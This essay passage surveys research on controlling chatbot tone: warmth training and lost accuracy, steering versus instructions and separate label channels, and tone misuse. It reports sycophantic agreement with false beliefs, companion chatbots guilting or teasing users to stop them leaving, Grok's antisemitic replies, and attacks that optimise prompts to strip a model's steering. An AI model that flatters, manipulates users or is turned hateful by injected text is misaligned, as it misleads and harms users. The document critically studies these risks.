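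### Warm training, cold training and warm prompts

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuning had damaged the models in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

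In the most informative check, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of cases.

Ibrahim and colleagues apparently made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If so, any fact lost in the warm rewrite would probably be missing from both sets, so lost facts are a less likely cause of the accuracy gap. But the cold instructions also removed reassurance and validation, which means the experiment compares two overall styles of reply, including any claims that come with them.

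Instructing the same three models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. Accuracy fell most when the user stated a false belief, by 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama.

### A challenge to the warmth explanation

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the earlier experiment lacked a crucial comparison with training on the same conversations in their original tone. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three models of about eight billion parameters on three versions of it: one with the original replies, one with warm rewrites, and one with rewrites in a tone chosen for the topic. The table gives averages for the three models.

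| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone chosen by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Medical exam questions | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Quality of counselling replies (score) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

On these tests, the warm rewrites lowered accuracy no more than the original replies did. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the drop was the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

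This is a serious objection for small models, but it doesn't explain why larger models stayed about as accurate after cold training on the same conversations. The tests also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues scored free-text answers, while Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and the medical questions, which leave less room for a warm reply to soften a correction. On Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test, the models gave the sycophantic answer at least 93% of the time before training, so the test could hardly detect an increase.

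A second experiment gives more reason to worry about warmth. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. In one version every reply was warm, and in the other the tone varied with the request: direct for maths, logic and law, firm when a user might want agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the average honesty score was 50% before training, 35% after uniformly warm training and 52% after training with varied tones. The uniformly warm models did slightly better on TruthfulQA and the medical questions, so the effect of warmth depended on the task.

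The effect of warm prompts also varied with their wording and the task. On GPT-4o-mini, a general warmth prompt based on Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions lowered trivia accuracy from 73.2% to 62.0%, while a prompt that asked for warmth with emotional content and directness with facts gave the best trivia score of the eight prompts tested. On Llama 3.1 8B, the general warmth prompt lowered accuracy in medical reasoning from 43.4% to 21.7% but raised it in maths from 39.0% to 64.6%. The gain in maths may have come from the prompt's detailed instructions, which perhaps helped the model reason.

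Adding emotion to the user's message had mixed effects too. It lowered accuracy in medical reasoning for five of the six models and versions tested. The original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering. But emotional messages made all six more honest on the pressure test.

Reward optimisation may also reduce accuracy. When Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen 2.5 7B for empathy, the model became more empathetic but recalled fewer facts and became less honest. They ran this experiment only once, on one model.

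### Whether a warm label would have the same cost

No study appears to have measured how much tone labels reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues trained each model towards a single tone, and Shi and colleagues' varied training used several tones but no labels for selecting one, so neither tested whether warm labels reduce accuracy as warmth training does.

Still, a warm label could plausibly make a model agree with false beliefs more often, if agreeing replies are marked warm more often than corrections. Suppose that when users state a false belief, 80% of the replies in the training text correct them and 20% agree. If the labeller marks 30% of the corrections and 60% of the agreeing replies as warm, a model that learns the label exactly will agree with the user 33% of the time when given the warm label. This rate depends heavily on how many of the corrections are warm. If only 3% are, the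 model will agree 83% of the time.

A second label for correctness could separate it from warmth, if the labeller can recognise mistakes and the model has seen enough replies that are both warm and correct. The developer could write more of these replies. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

Labels might also confine the extra errors to warm replies. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune one model on both the warm and cold rewrites from Ibrahim and colleagues, with a label on each reply, then ask it the same questions with the warm label, the cold label and no label. If the extra errors appeared only with the warm label, a user could switch to the cold one for a question about medication. If they appeared with both labels, the warm text would have made the model less accurate in both tones.

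## Labels, prompts and settings as ways to steer tone

A user who wants a warm reply can also just ask for one, since modern chatbots follow written instructions. Whether it is still worthwhile to label a whole training collection for tone depends on how reliably those instructions work and who else can give them.

### How well instructions set a tone

In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) compared instructions with activation steering on nine chat models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. They asked open-ended questions in nine languages and added an instruction, such as "Respond humorously," to each question.

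To steer a model instead, they averaged its internal activity on texts with the tone and on texts without it. The difference gives a direction, d, which they added to the activity h at every layer while the model wrote:

h ← h + γd

The constant version uses the same strength, γ, throughout. The adaptive version calculates the strength from h, so it can push less where the reply already has the tone.

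Another language model, Qwen3-8B, rated each reply from 0 to 2 for tone and from 0 to 2 for relevance to the question. With both averages expressed as a share of the maximum, the score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × tone × relevance / (tone + relevance)

A low value for either lowers the score, so a good joke that ignores the question scores low. Replies that were all relevant but neither formal nor informal would score 67 for both tones. The table shows averages for the nine models.

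| Requested tone | Instruction | Constant steering | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Serious | 98.2 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| Humorous | 83.9 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Informal | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |

Instructions did very well on the formal and serious tones, which chatbots usually use anyway, and worse on the tones that required a change. The informal score is well below the 67 that neutral replies would earn, so unless many replies were irrelevant, the models on average stayed closer to formal than to informal even when told to write "in a relaxed, conversational way". The rating also counted polite pronouns and honorifics, so a chatty reply in Japanese could have lost points for polite verb endings.

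Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With an instruction, Gemma 2 2B scored 76.3 for informality, while the larger Llama 3.1 8B scored only 16.3. Constant steering made Qwen 2.5 14B more humorous than an instruction did (94.7 against 82.4), but it failed almost completely on Aya Expanse 8B (3.3 against 95.3). A developer would have to test each method on each model. Today's leading models are much larger than these and probably follow tone instructions better.

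Requests for a tone and a language together were harder, and neither instructions nor steering was consistently better at them. When Llama 3.1 8B had to be humorous in a specified language, instructions scored 70.4 on average, while steering scored about 80 after the researchers trained the adaptive strengths for tone and language together. For informality, steering with the same training scored about 20, compared with 38 for instructions.

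### What stronger steering costs

Activation steering is appealing because, unlike instructions, it has a numerical strength setting. In *From Black Box to Controller* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), this setting controls how much the software amplifies selected features of the model's activity. The researchers gave GPT-2 negative openings and measured how often it continued them positively.

| Strength | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
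|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| 0.1 | 35.5% | 27.3 |
| 0.6 | 98.4% | 33.8 |
| 1.5 | 99.0% | 85.8 |
| 2.1 | 99.2% | 125.8 |

Almost all of the gain in positivity came by a strength of 0.6. Beyond that, perplexity nearly quadrupled for less than one percentage point of extra positivity. Moving a slider from 0.1 to 0.6 would therefore change the tone much more than moving it from 0.6 to 2.1.

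Perplexity may be a poor measure of the damage, though. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found no correlation between perplexity and a language model's ratings of fluency. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it gets a low perplexity, while an original sentence gets a high one. The proportion of different words in a text tracked the fluency ratings much better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This makes the perplexity figures in earlier comparisons of labels, rewards and steering, including those for Quark, weaker evidence of fluency.

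Macocco and colleagues mainly tested whether they could make four models write about each of 60 subjects, such as carrots, in response to requests like "Tell a story". They tested each model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Before that training, steering could introduce the subject, but the text often made little sense. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". After the training, steering hardly worked, and the models answered the request fluently but rarely wrote about the subject. Instructions and fine-tuning introduced the subject more reliably and with less damage to fluency.

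When the aim was to remove toxicity, the order reversed, and steering did better than either of the other two methods. This could matter for tone because "don't be sarcastic" is also a request to remove something. But the researchers tried to remove only toxicity and didn't test other tones.

Gurgurov and colleagues successfully steered instruction-trained models, which seems to conflict with these results. They steered at every layer and tuned the strength for each model and tone, which may explain part of the difference. Formality is also easier to steer toward than carrots, since almost any question can be answered formally.

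Steering can also affect more than the intended tone. *ORBIT*, the study of steering several qualities at once, measured the angles between tone directions in Llama 3.2 3B. At one layer, the cosine between the casual and empathetic directions was 0.46, so pushing the model's activity one unit towards casual also moves it 0.46 units towards empathetic. The cosine between concise and expert was −0.45, so steering towards a brief, expert reply combines two directions that partly cancel each other.

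Steering can also make a model less accurate on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The two Llama models that Gurgurov and colleagues studied averaged 70.7% on four such tests without steering, 68.1% with adaptive steering and 62.3% with constant steering. The eight-point drop from constant steering would be hard to justify in an assistant that answers medical questions.

### Labels in a separate channel

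An instruction is in the same context as everything else the model reads, so a pasted email, a web page or a later message can contradict it. The model then has to determine which to follow. Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle-3B, a model that receives its labels by another route.

The researchers took the labels from Gemma 3 4B, an existing language model. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, had already identified 65,536 features in Gemma. Many were unclear or redundant, so another language model selected 16,261 good ones. The researchers then grouped those with similar meanings and kept the 844 groups that best covered the training text. Each group became a label with a written description.

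The training text was educational web pages, cut into segments of roughly 256 tokens. Gemma processed each segment separately, and its active features determined the segment's labels. Mancelle learned to predict the text given a selection of these labels, usually along with some labels marked as absent.

The model's encoder reads the labels, and its decoder writes the text. The decoder can use the encoder's results at every layer, but nothing passes from the text back to the encoder. A sentence in the conversation can still influence what the model writes next, but it can't change the labels.

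The researchers also had to make the labels useful for prediction, because the model could often guess the next segment from the preceding text. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, they swapped in a continuation from elsewhere, so a page about tulips might suddenly turn to tax law. The labels helped the model predict these changes when the earlier text could not.

Mancelle also learns to predict the next segment's labels. When nobody sets them, it uses its own predictions, so it can write without supervision. To steer it, the user blends the mix of labels they want with the predicted mix.

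### Steering without an attack

For comparison, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, which is similar to Mancelle in size and amount of pretraining, on most of the same conversations. They then trained two versions further on 361,000 replies that GPT-4.1-mini had written to fit a particular concept. They gave the concept to one version as a written instruction before each request, and to the other as a list of labels with levels, in the style of SteerLM. They also tested Qwen 2.5 3B with instructions but no extra training. Qwen is a stronger model that had trained on over 10 trillion tokens, compared with about 500 billion, including repeats, for Mancelle's pretraining.

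The test used 100 concepts with ten requests each, and a language model rated the replies from 0 to 2.

| Model and method | Concept present | Request followed | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, labels fitted from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle, labels chosen from a one-sentence description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, instruction only | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, trained on instructions | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
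| Pythia, trained on SteerLM-style labels | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Pythia, activation steering | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, instruction only | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |

The instruction-trained Pythia beat Mancelle on all three measures. Qwen introduced the concept about as well as Mancelle, within the margin of error, and wrote much better. On this evidence, a developer whose users all cooperate has little reason to build a separate channel.

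But Pythia's improvement from 0.45 to 1.61 also weakens the original objection to labels. Training a model on replies with a description in front of each is conditional training with the labels written in ordinary words. A model can "simply be told" to adopt a tone because it has learned from examples how such words should change a reply. The results therefore favour plain-language labels over coded lists, at least in post-training, but they don't show that a model can do without labelled examples.

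Mancelle's low fluency seems to come mostly from the model itself. Its combined score for fluency and following the request was only 1.33 without steering and fell to 1.19 at full strength. Activation steering damaged Pythia's text much sooner. At a strength that raised the concept score to 0.82, the combined quality score fell from 1.44 to 0.25.

The concepts were subjects such as electrical circuits, not tones, so the experiment doesn't show how well Mancelle would adopt a tender or dry tone. The researchers told GPT-4.1-mini not to change any correct answer when it wrote the training replies, but 14.6% of the replies with a checkable answer contradicted its ordinary reply to the same request, and the researchers removed them. A subject affects a reply's content more than a tone does, but anyone who has a model rewrite training text in many tones should probably run a similar check.

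### Steering under attack

The results changed when an attacker tried to undo the steering. In the first attack, software searched for text that would remove the concept when added to the user's request. It had access only to the model's replies and tried up to eight proposals for each of 50 concepts.

| Model and method | Concept before | Concept after | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, labels fitted from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% |
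| Pythia, trained on instructions | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |
| Pythia, trained on SteerLM-style labels | 1.26 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Qwen, instruction only | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |
| SmolLM3 3B, instruction only | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% |

Qwen and SmolLM3 lost at least half of their steering after a single proposal, and their replies became more fluent as the concept disappeared. So an instruction that works well for a cooperative user can be easy for an uncooperative one to cancel.

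Mancelle kept the largest share of the concept, but the instruction-trained Pythia still had more of it left at the end. Castillo and colleagues point out that their comparison favoured Pythia, which was tested with the same kind of instruction it was trained on, while Mancelle was tested with a mix of labels it had not trained on in that form.

The difference was clearer under stronger attacks. In one, a second model learned by reinforcement to write the extra text. It removed 2 of 37 concepts from Mancelle, 11 of 33 from the version with SteerLM-style labels and 21 of 47 from the instruction-trained version. When the attacker could use the model's internal calculations to optimise the input, Mancelle kept at least 81% of its steering, while the two trained versions of Pythia kept 33% to 42%. An attacker who can change the model's internal activity directly can still remove much of Mancelle's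 steering, so the separate channel offers little protection once someone has downloaded the model.

Mancelle and Pythia have other differences besides the channel, including their pretraining text. The fairest test compared two smaller models of about 400 million parameters, trained on the same data with the same recipe, only one of which had the channel. After the attacks on the input, the model with the channel had concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50, while the best method on the other model scored at most 0.83. This is good evidence that the channel itself helps, although only at a small scale.

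### What each method costs

An instruction takes one sentence and some extra computation. Activation steering requires access to the model's internals and examples of the tone. Gurgurov and colleagues used 1,800 texts for most directions, then 80 more to train and check each set of adaptive strengths. They had to repeat this work for every model, but it didn't change the model's own weights.

Labels take the most work at the beginning; after that, steering the model takes no more effort than writing an instruction. Labelling took only 5–10% of Mancelle's computing budget because training went over the same labelled text nearly ten times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to train for the same length without repeating any would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

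Mancelle also did slightly worse than Pythia on most tests of ability. It scored 35.0% on MMLU against Pythia's 38.6%, and 14.0% on a programming test against Pythia's 15.2%. It did slightly better on one set of difficult science questions. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to repeated training text. If they are right, fresh text would fix the problem, but the developer would have to pay to label it.

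### Keeping a tone through a long conversation

These comparisons used single requests and replies of 100 to 256 tokens, so they give little direct evidence about long conversations, though the way each method works suggests the methods would differ there.

Everything that follows an instruction at the start of a conversation can weaken its effect. Suppose the instruction makes a warm reply 100 times as likely as a blunt one, and each curt exchange halves those odds. After seven such exchanges, the odds are 100 to 128, and a blunt reply is more likely. Real conversations won't follow such a neat rule, but a tone can fade in this way without anyone asking for a change.

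Activation steering changes the model's activations at every token, and Mancelle can receive its labels again every two sentences or so, so both should resist this kind of drift. But a developer can have the software repeat a written instruction before each reply. Some of the advantage therefore comes from repetition, which any method can use. A fair test would repeat the instruction as often as the label.

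### Tone settings in ChatGPT

Products already offer settings that resemble tone labels. ChatGPT users can choose from the base styles OpenAI lists: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. They can also set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists to "More", "Default" or "Less", according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reports that these additional settings arrived in December 2025, about a month after the Professional, Candid and Quirky styles.

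OpenAI doesn't explain on its help pages how a setting reaches the model. A menu with three options could add a hidden instruction, select a control token or do something else, and the menu's appearance doesn't show which.

OpenAI says that a style doesn't change ChatGPT's abilities or safety rules, and that less warmth should mean a more neutral tone with "the same response length and completeness". A user who has chosen the Friendly style and asks for code to calculate shipping costs should get ordinary code, without chatty remarks.

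Like Lambert's two replies about the presentation, OpenAI's examples differ in their advice as well as their manner. For a request for interview tips, the warmer reply opens with "You've got this", which is a prediction as well as encouragement, and recommends a few strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team. The less warm reply leaves out that opening and adds company research and a reminder to confirm the logistics. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, the Friendly reply starts with "Probably", while the Efficient one says there isn't enough information to tell. These are illustrations rather than measurements, and two replies in the same style might differ as much.

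### Who chooses the tone

ChatGPT's menus let users choose a tone, but OpenAI decides which options they include, what Default sounds like, and what happens when preferences conflict. A saved memory that the user prefers serious replies, or an instruction during the conversation, can override a playful style. For an email or a résumé, the request and its context determine the tone.

Businesses that build an assistant on OpenAI's models can set its tone with written instructions. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* provides samples for professional, efficient, fact-based and exploratory assistants. The professional sample describes the relationship with the user as "cordial but transactional". The fact-based one tells the model to give criticism kindly, but not to agree with claims that conflict with the evidence. That second rule affects what the assistant says, although OpenAI advises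 businesses to use personalities only to shape how it responds. Including the rule alongside a request for kindness seems sensible, because training a model to be warm can make it less accurate.

A business can also let its customers choose some of the tone. The professional instruction calls for businesslike language unless the user asks for something else, and the efficient one allows conversational language only if the user uses it first.

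When nobody specifies a tone, the model has to choose one. Mancelle's predicted labels let a developer inspect that choice in advance, as refusal tokens do for refusals. The labels may also be a weakness because they depend on the conversation. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate them, but expect this to require access to the model's internals.

Who controls a tone label matters more when text can't overwrite it. A bank might want its assistant to stay calm however much a customer swears, and a protected label would help. But a customer who has just reported a death might reasonably ask the same assistant to stop being so cheerful. The model could comply if an ordinary instruction had set its tone, but with a protected label the request may have little effect unless the software recognises it and changes the label, or the bank gives the customer a way to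 change it.

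## Misuse of emotional tones

Control over tone can do more serious harm than a fixed cheerful tone, which is usually just irritating. Someone can ask a model for a stream of insults to send to a former colleague. A company can have its chatbot act hurt when a lonely user tries to log off. A chatbot that posts in public can pick up its tone from one person and use it on another. Most chatbots can already do all of this if instructed to, so the relevant risk is what tone labels add compared with a model that has a single rewarded tone and follows instructions.

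### Abuse written on request

A model rewarded for a single tone can still be hostile, and a little fine-tuning can make hostility its default. In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned the open model GPT-J, without tone labels, on millions of posts that anyone could collect from a 4chan board known for hateful content. The model learned to write like the board's users, and Kilcher had it post there without telling them it was a model.

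A hostile label would make abuse easier to generate, but how useful it would be to an abuser depends on the training text. A model trained on plenty of real abuse would probably be closer to Niu and Bansal's very rude chatbot than to SteerLM, which stayed mild even at its highest toxicity setting.

Tone is only part of what makes a message abusive. A blackmail letter can be courteous, and friends may insult each other as a joke. Controls on tone can therefore supplement rules about content but can't replace them.

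### Blocking and logging a label

Once a tone has a label, software can restrict the tone by restricting the label. Korbak and colleagues blocked their model from writing its own labels, so it couldn't switch to "bad" halfway through a text. *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes separate tags for emotions and kinds of behaviour, which could be blocked in the same way. Software could allow the "angry" tag when a model writes fiction but block it in a customer service bot, whatever the customer wrote. It could also make a tag less probable without banning it, so that the tone appeared only where the conversation clearly called for it.

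The software can record a blocked tag's probability before setting it to zero. Suppose a bank's assistant normally gives the "hostile" tag a probability of 0.1%, and this rises to 30% after a customer pastes in a long document. The customer still gets a civil reply, and the bank learns that something in the document was pushing the model towards hostility. This works only if the model has learned to predict the labels, and some developers leave them out of the prediction task.

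A company that hosts a model can also restrict who can use a label. For example, it could let only a team that trains content moderators use the hostile label, and log each use. But the model will probably also follow written instructions, so a user without access to the label could ask for an insult in plain words. The company would still have to detect such requests, as it would with any chatbot.

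The essay goes too far in arguing that banning the bad tags will stop the model from ever playing a character it predicts will behave badly. Models don't follow labels that strictly, as Jain and colleagues found with refusal tokens. A model can also write something hostile that its labels never covered, such as sarcastic praise that the original classifier labelled as kind. The essay does acknowledge that developers have to list the unwanted behaviours in advance, that skilled attackers can probably fool the classifiers, and that changing the tags means repeating expensive training.

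### What blocking leaves in the model

The block is in the software that runs the model, but the hostile tone remains in the weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the block and request the tone. Labels therefore make abuse of open models somewhat more convenient. The effect is probably small, because Kilcher's experiment shows how little an abuser needs to retrain a model without labels. On a hosted service, the logs and restrictions could outweigh the added convenience if the company also checks written requests.

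### Guilt and curiosity at the end of a conversation

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and many earn more the longer people use them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six popular apps, and say after four exchanges that it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply was emotionally manipulative.

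An average of 37.4% of replies on five of the apps were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. Companion chatbots evidently don't need such replies, though the audit doesn't show whether the other companies designed the manipulative replies or their models learned them in training.

The researchers then tested how these replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a prewritten goodbye, and got either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

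| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demand for an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
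| Plea not to leave | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary farewell, though enjoyment wasn't the reason. The hint made people curious. The other replies made some people answer in anger, and many others answered out of politeness. About three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. Guilt didn't explain any of the effect, possibly because people had known the chatbot for only fifteen minutes. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

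These experiments don't isolate tone, because the replies also differ in content. The plea includes the claim "I exist solely for you", and the hint withholds information. The results still matter for tone labels because the most effective reply was mild and polite. A developer who blocked a "needy" label would probably stop the plea but not the hint, which kept people more than twice as long and didn't make them more likely to want to quit the app.

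### Whether warmth persuades

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, came closer to varying tone alone. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked with an assistant that argued against the experts and used the same prepared arguments with everyone. The warm version of the assistant praised the participant's questions and added emoji. Some participants also got explanations framed around their own work or hobbies.

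The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and personal framing alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as the neutral one. Neither warmth nor personal framing detectably changed people's decisions. In all four versions, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

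This is good evidence against the idea that any added warmth makes an argument more persuasive, but it covers only one kind of warmth. Emoji and "Great question" may have sounded insincere in a discussion of flood risk. The warm replies were also easier to read, and when the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the effect of warmth was no longer statistically significant. The participants had nothing at stake, whereas someone deciding whether to leave a partner might respond differently to a gentle voice.

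A larger experiment tested persuasion that people hadn't asked for. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters who had used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of those groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

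The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one. The covert group had little exposure to the argument, since the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the group never encountered it. Even so, people in that group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

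Velez and colleagues varied whether the chatbot argued and how openly, but not its tone. Their result may not apply to tone, because a chatbot can argue covertly only when a suitable subject comes up, while it can covertly change its tone in every reply. A company could make its chatbot a little warmer in all conversations, including those about recipes. The flood-barrier experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would change people's opinions, but it could still affect how attached they become to the chatbot.

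### Warmth and attachment over a month

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used activation steering to study attachment. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking", and assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

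The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. People who used the relationship-seeking versions were also more attached to them. They reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, a difference that grew over the month, and they were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the colder versions.

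The steering also changed content. The relationship-seeking versions talked about themselves and claimed to have had experiences, so the results don't separate the effect of a warm tone from the effect of those claims. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes another four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which the mode of conversation (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) influenced emotional dependence. Comparing the two voices would come closer to isolating the effect of manner than comparing either with text, which also changes the medium.

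These findings count against rewarding a single tone at least as much as against using labels. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at a moderate strength of 0.5, and that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. They argue that ratings of single conversations overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model after a month. A reward based on such ratings can therefore make everyone's default tone warmer than they would choose in the long run. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o shows that a company can do something similar by accident. With labels, a user could choose a cooler tone, which might also make the answers more accurate.

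A company can also label text by its effect on users, and this is the clearest way labels could become a tool for manipulation. Suppose a companion app adds the label "stayed" to each old conversation in which the user kept talking after saying goodbye. If 5% of the chatbot's replies to goodbyes hinted at one more thing to say, and 60% of users stayed after a hint but only 10% after other replies, hints would make up 24% of the replies labelled "stayed". A model that learned this label would use hints almost five times as often when given it, even though nobody had labelled anything as manipulative. Rewarding the model whenever users stayed would have a similar effect and could make hints even more common. In both cases the danger comes from what the company chooses to measure, but an auditor could at least see from a name such as "stayed" what the label was for.

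### When other people set the tone: Grok in July 2025

Grok is xAI's chatbot, which people on the social network X can bring into a public thread by tagging it. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on 7 July had accidentally added outdated instructions, which stayed in place for 16 hours.

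After testing the instructions, xAI blamed three of them. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its reply, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, the instruction about tone made Grok prioritize matching the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over answering responsibly or refusing.

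If that account is right, the people who wrote the earlier posts were in effect choosing Grok's tone for everyone else who read its replies. But tone was only part of the problem. *groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's statement, lists other instructions from the same update, including one that called Grok "maximally based" and one that told it not to defer to mainstream authority. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had earlier updated Grok's published instructions, over the 4 July weekend, to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. That instruction concerns what Grok says rather than its tone, and it isn't among those xAI blamed. xAI's statement gives no figures from its tests, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the instruction about tone contributed.

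Grok went wrong without tone labels. A few lines of instructions were enough to override whatever default tone it had, so training on every tone would probably have added little to the risk. A civil label in a separate channel might have helped, because the posts in a thread couldn't have changed it. But Grok could still have made hateful claims in a civil tone, and the label offers no protection against the company itself. A company that wants a provocative chatbot can set a provocative label, and the people who read the replies have no say in that choice.

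### What the law covers

Few laws deal directly with a chatbot's emotional manner. California's companion chatbot law, *SB 243* (2025), has mostly applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations and exempts customer service bots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The law doesn't prohibit chatbots from using guilt or flattery, or from pleading with users to stay.

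A later California bill would go further for children. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyzes the bill as amended in June 2026. Operators would have to prevent companion chatbots from claiming to be conscious or discouraging children from taking breaks. Chatbots also couldn't be "excessively sycophantic" with children, which the bill defines as validating a user's wishes in order to keep them engaged, to a degree likely to impair their autonomy or decisions. The bill would therefore allow warm but honest replies. That version gave operators until July 2027 to comply.

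The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whatever their tone, but only if they seriously distort people's decisions and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a system that presses a lonely user to spend their savings on a virtual partner, but it is very unlikely to cover one that keeps someone in a conversation for another minute and a half.

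China's internet regulator addressed goodbyes more directly in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft required emotional companionship services to give users an easy way to leave and not to obstruct them when they tried. A chatbot that refused to end the conversation would clearly have broken that rule, but one that politely hinted it had one more thing to say might not have, since the user could still leave.
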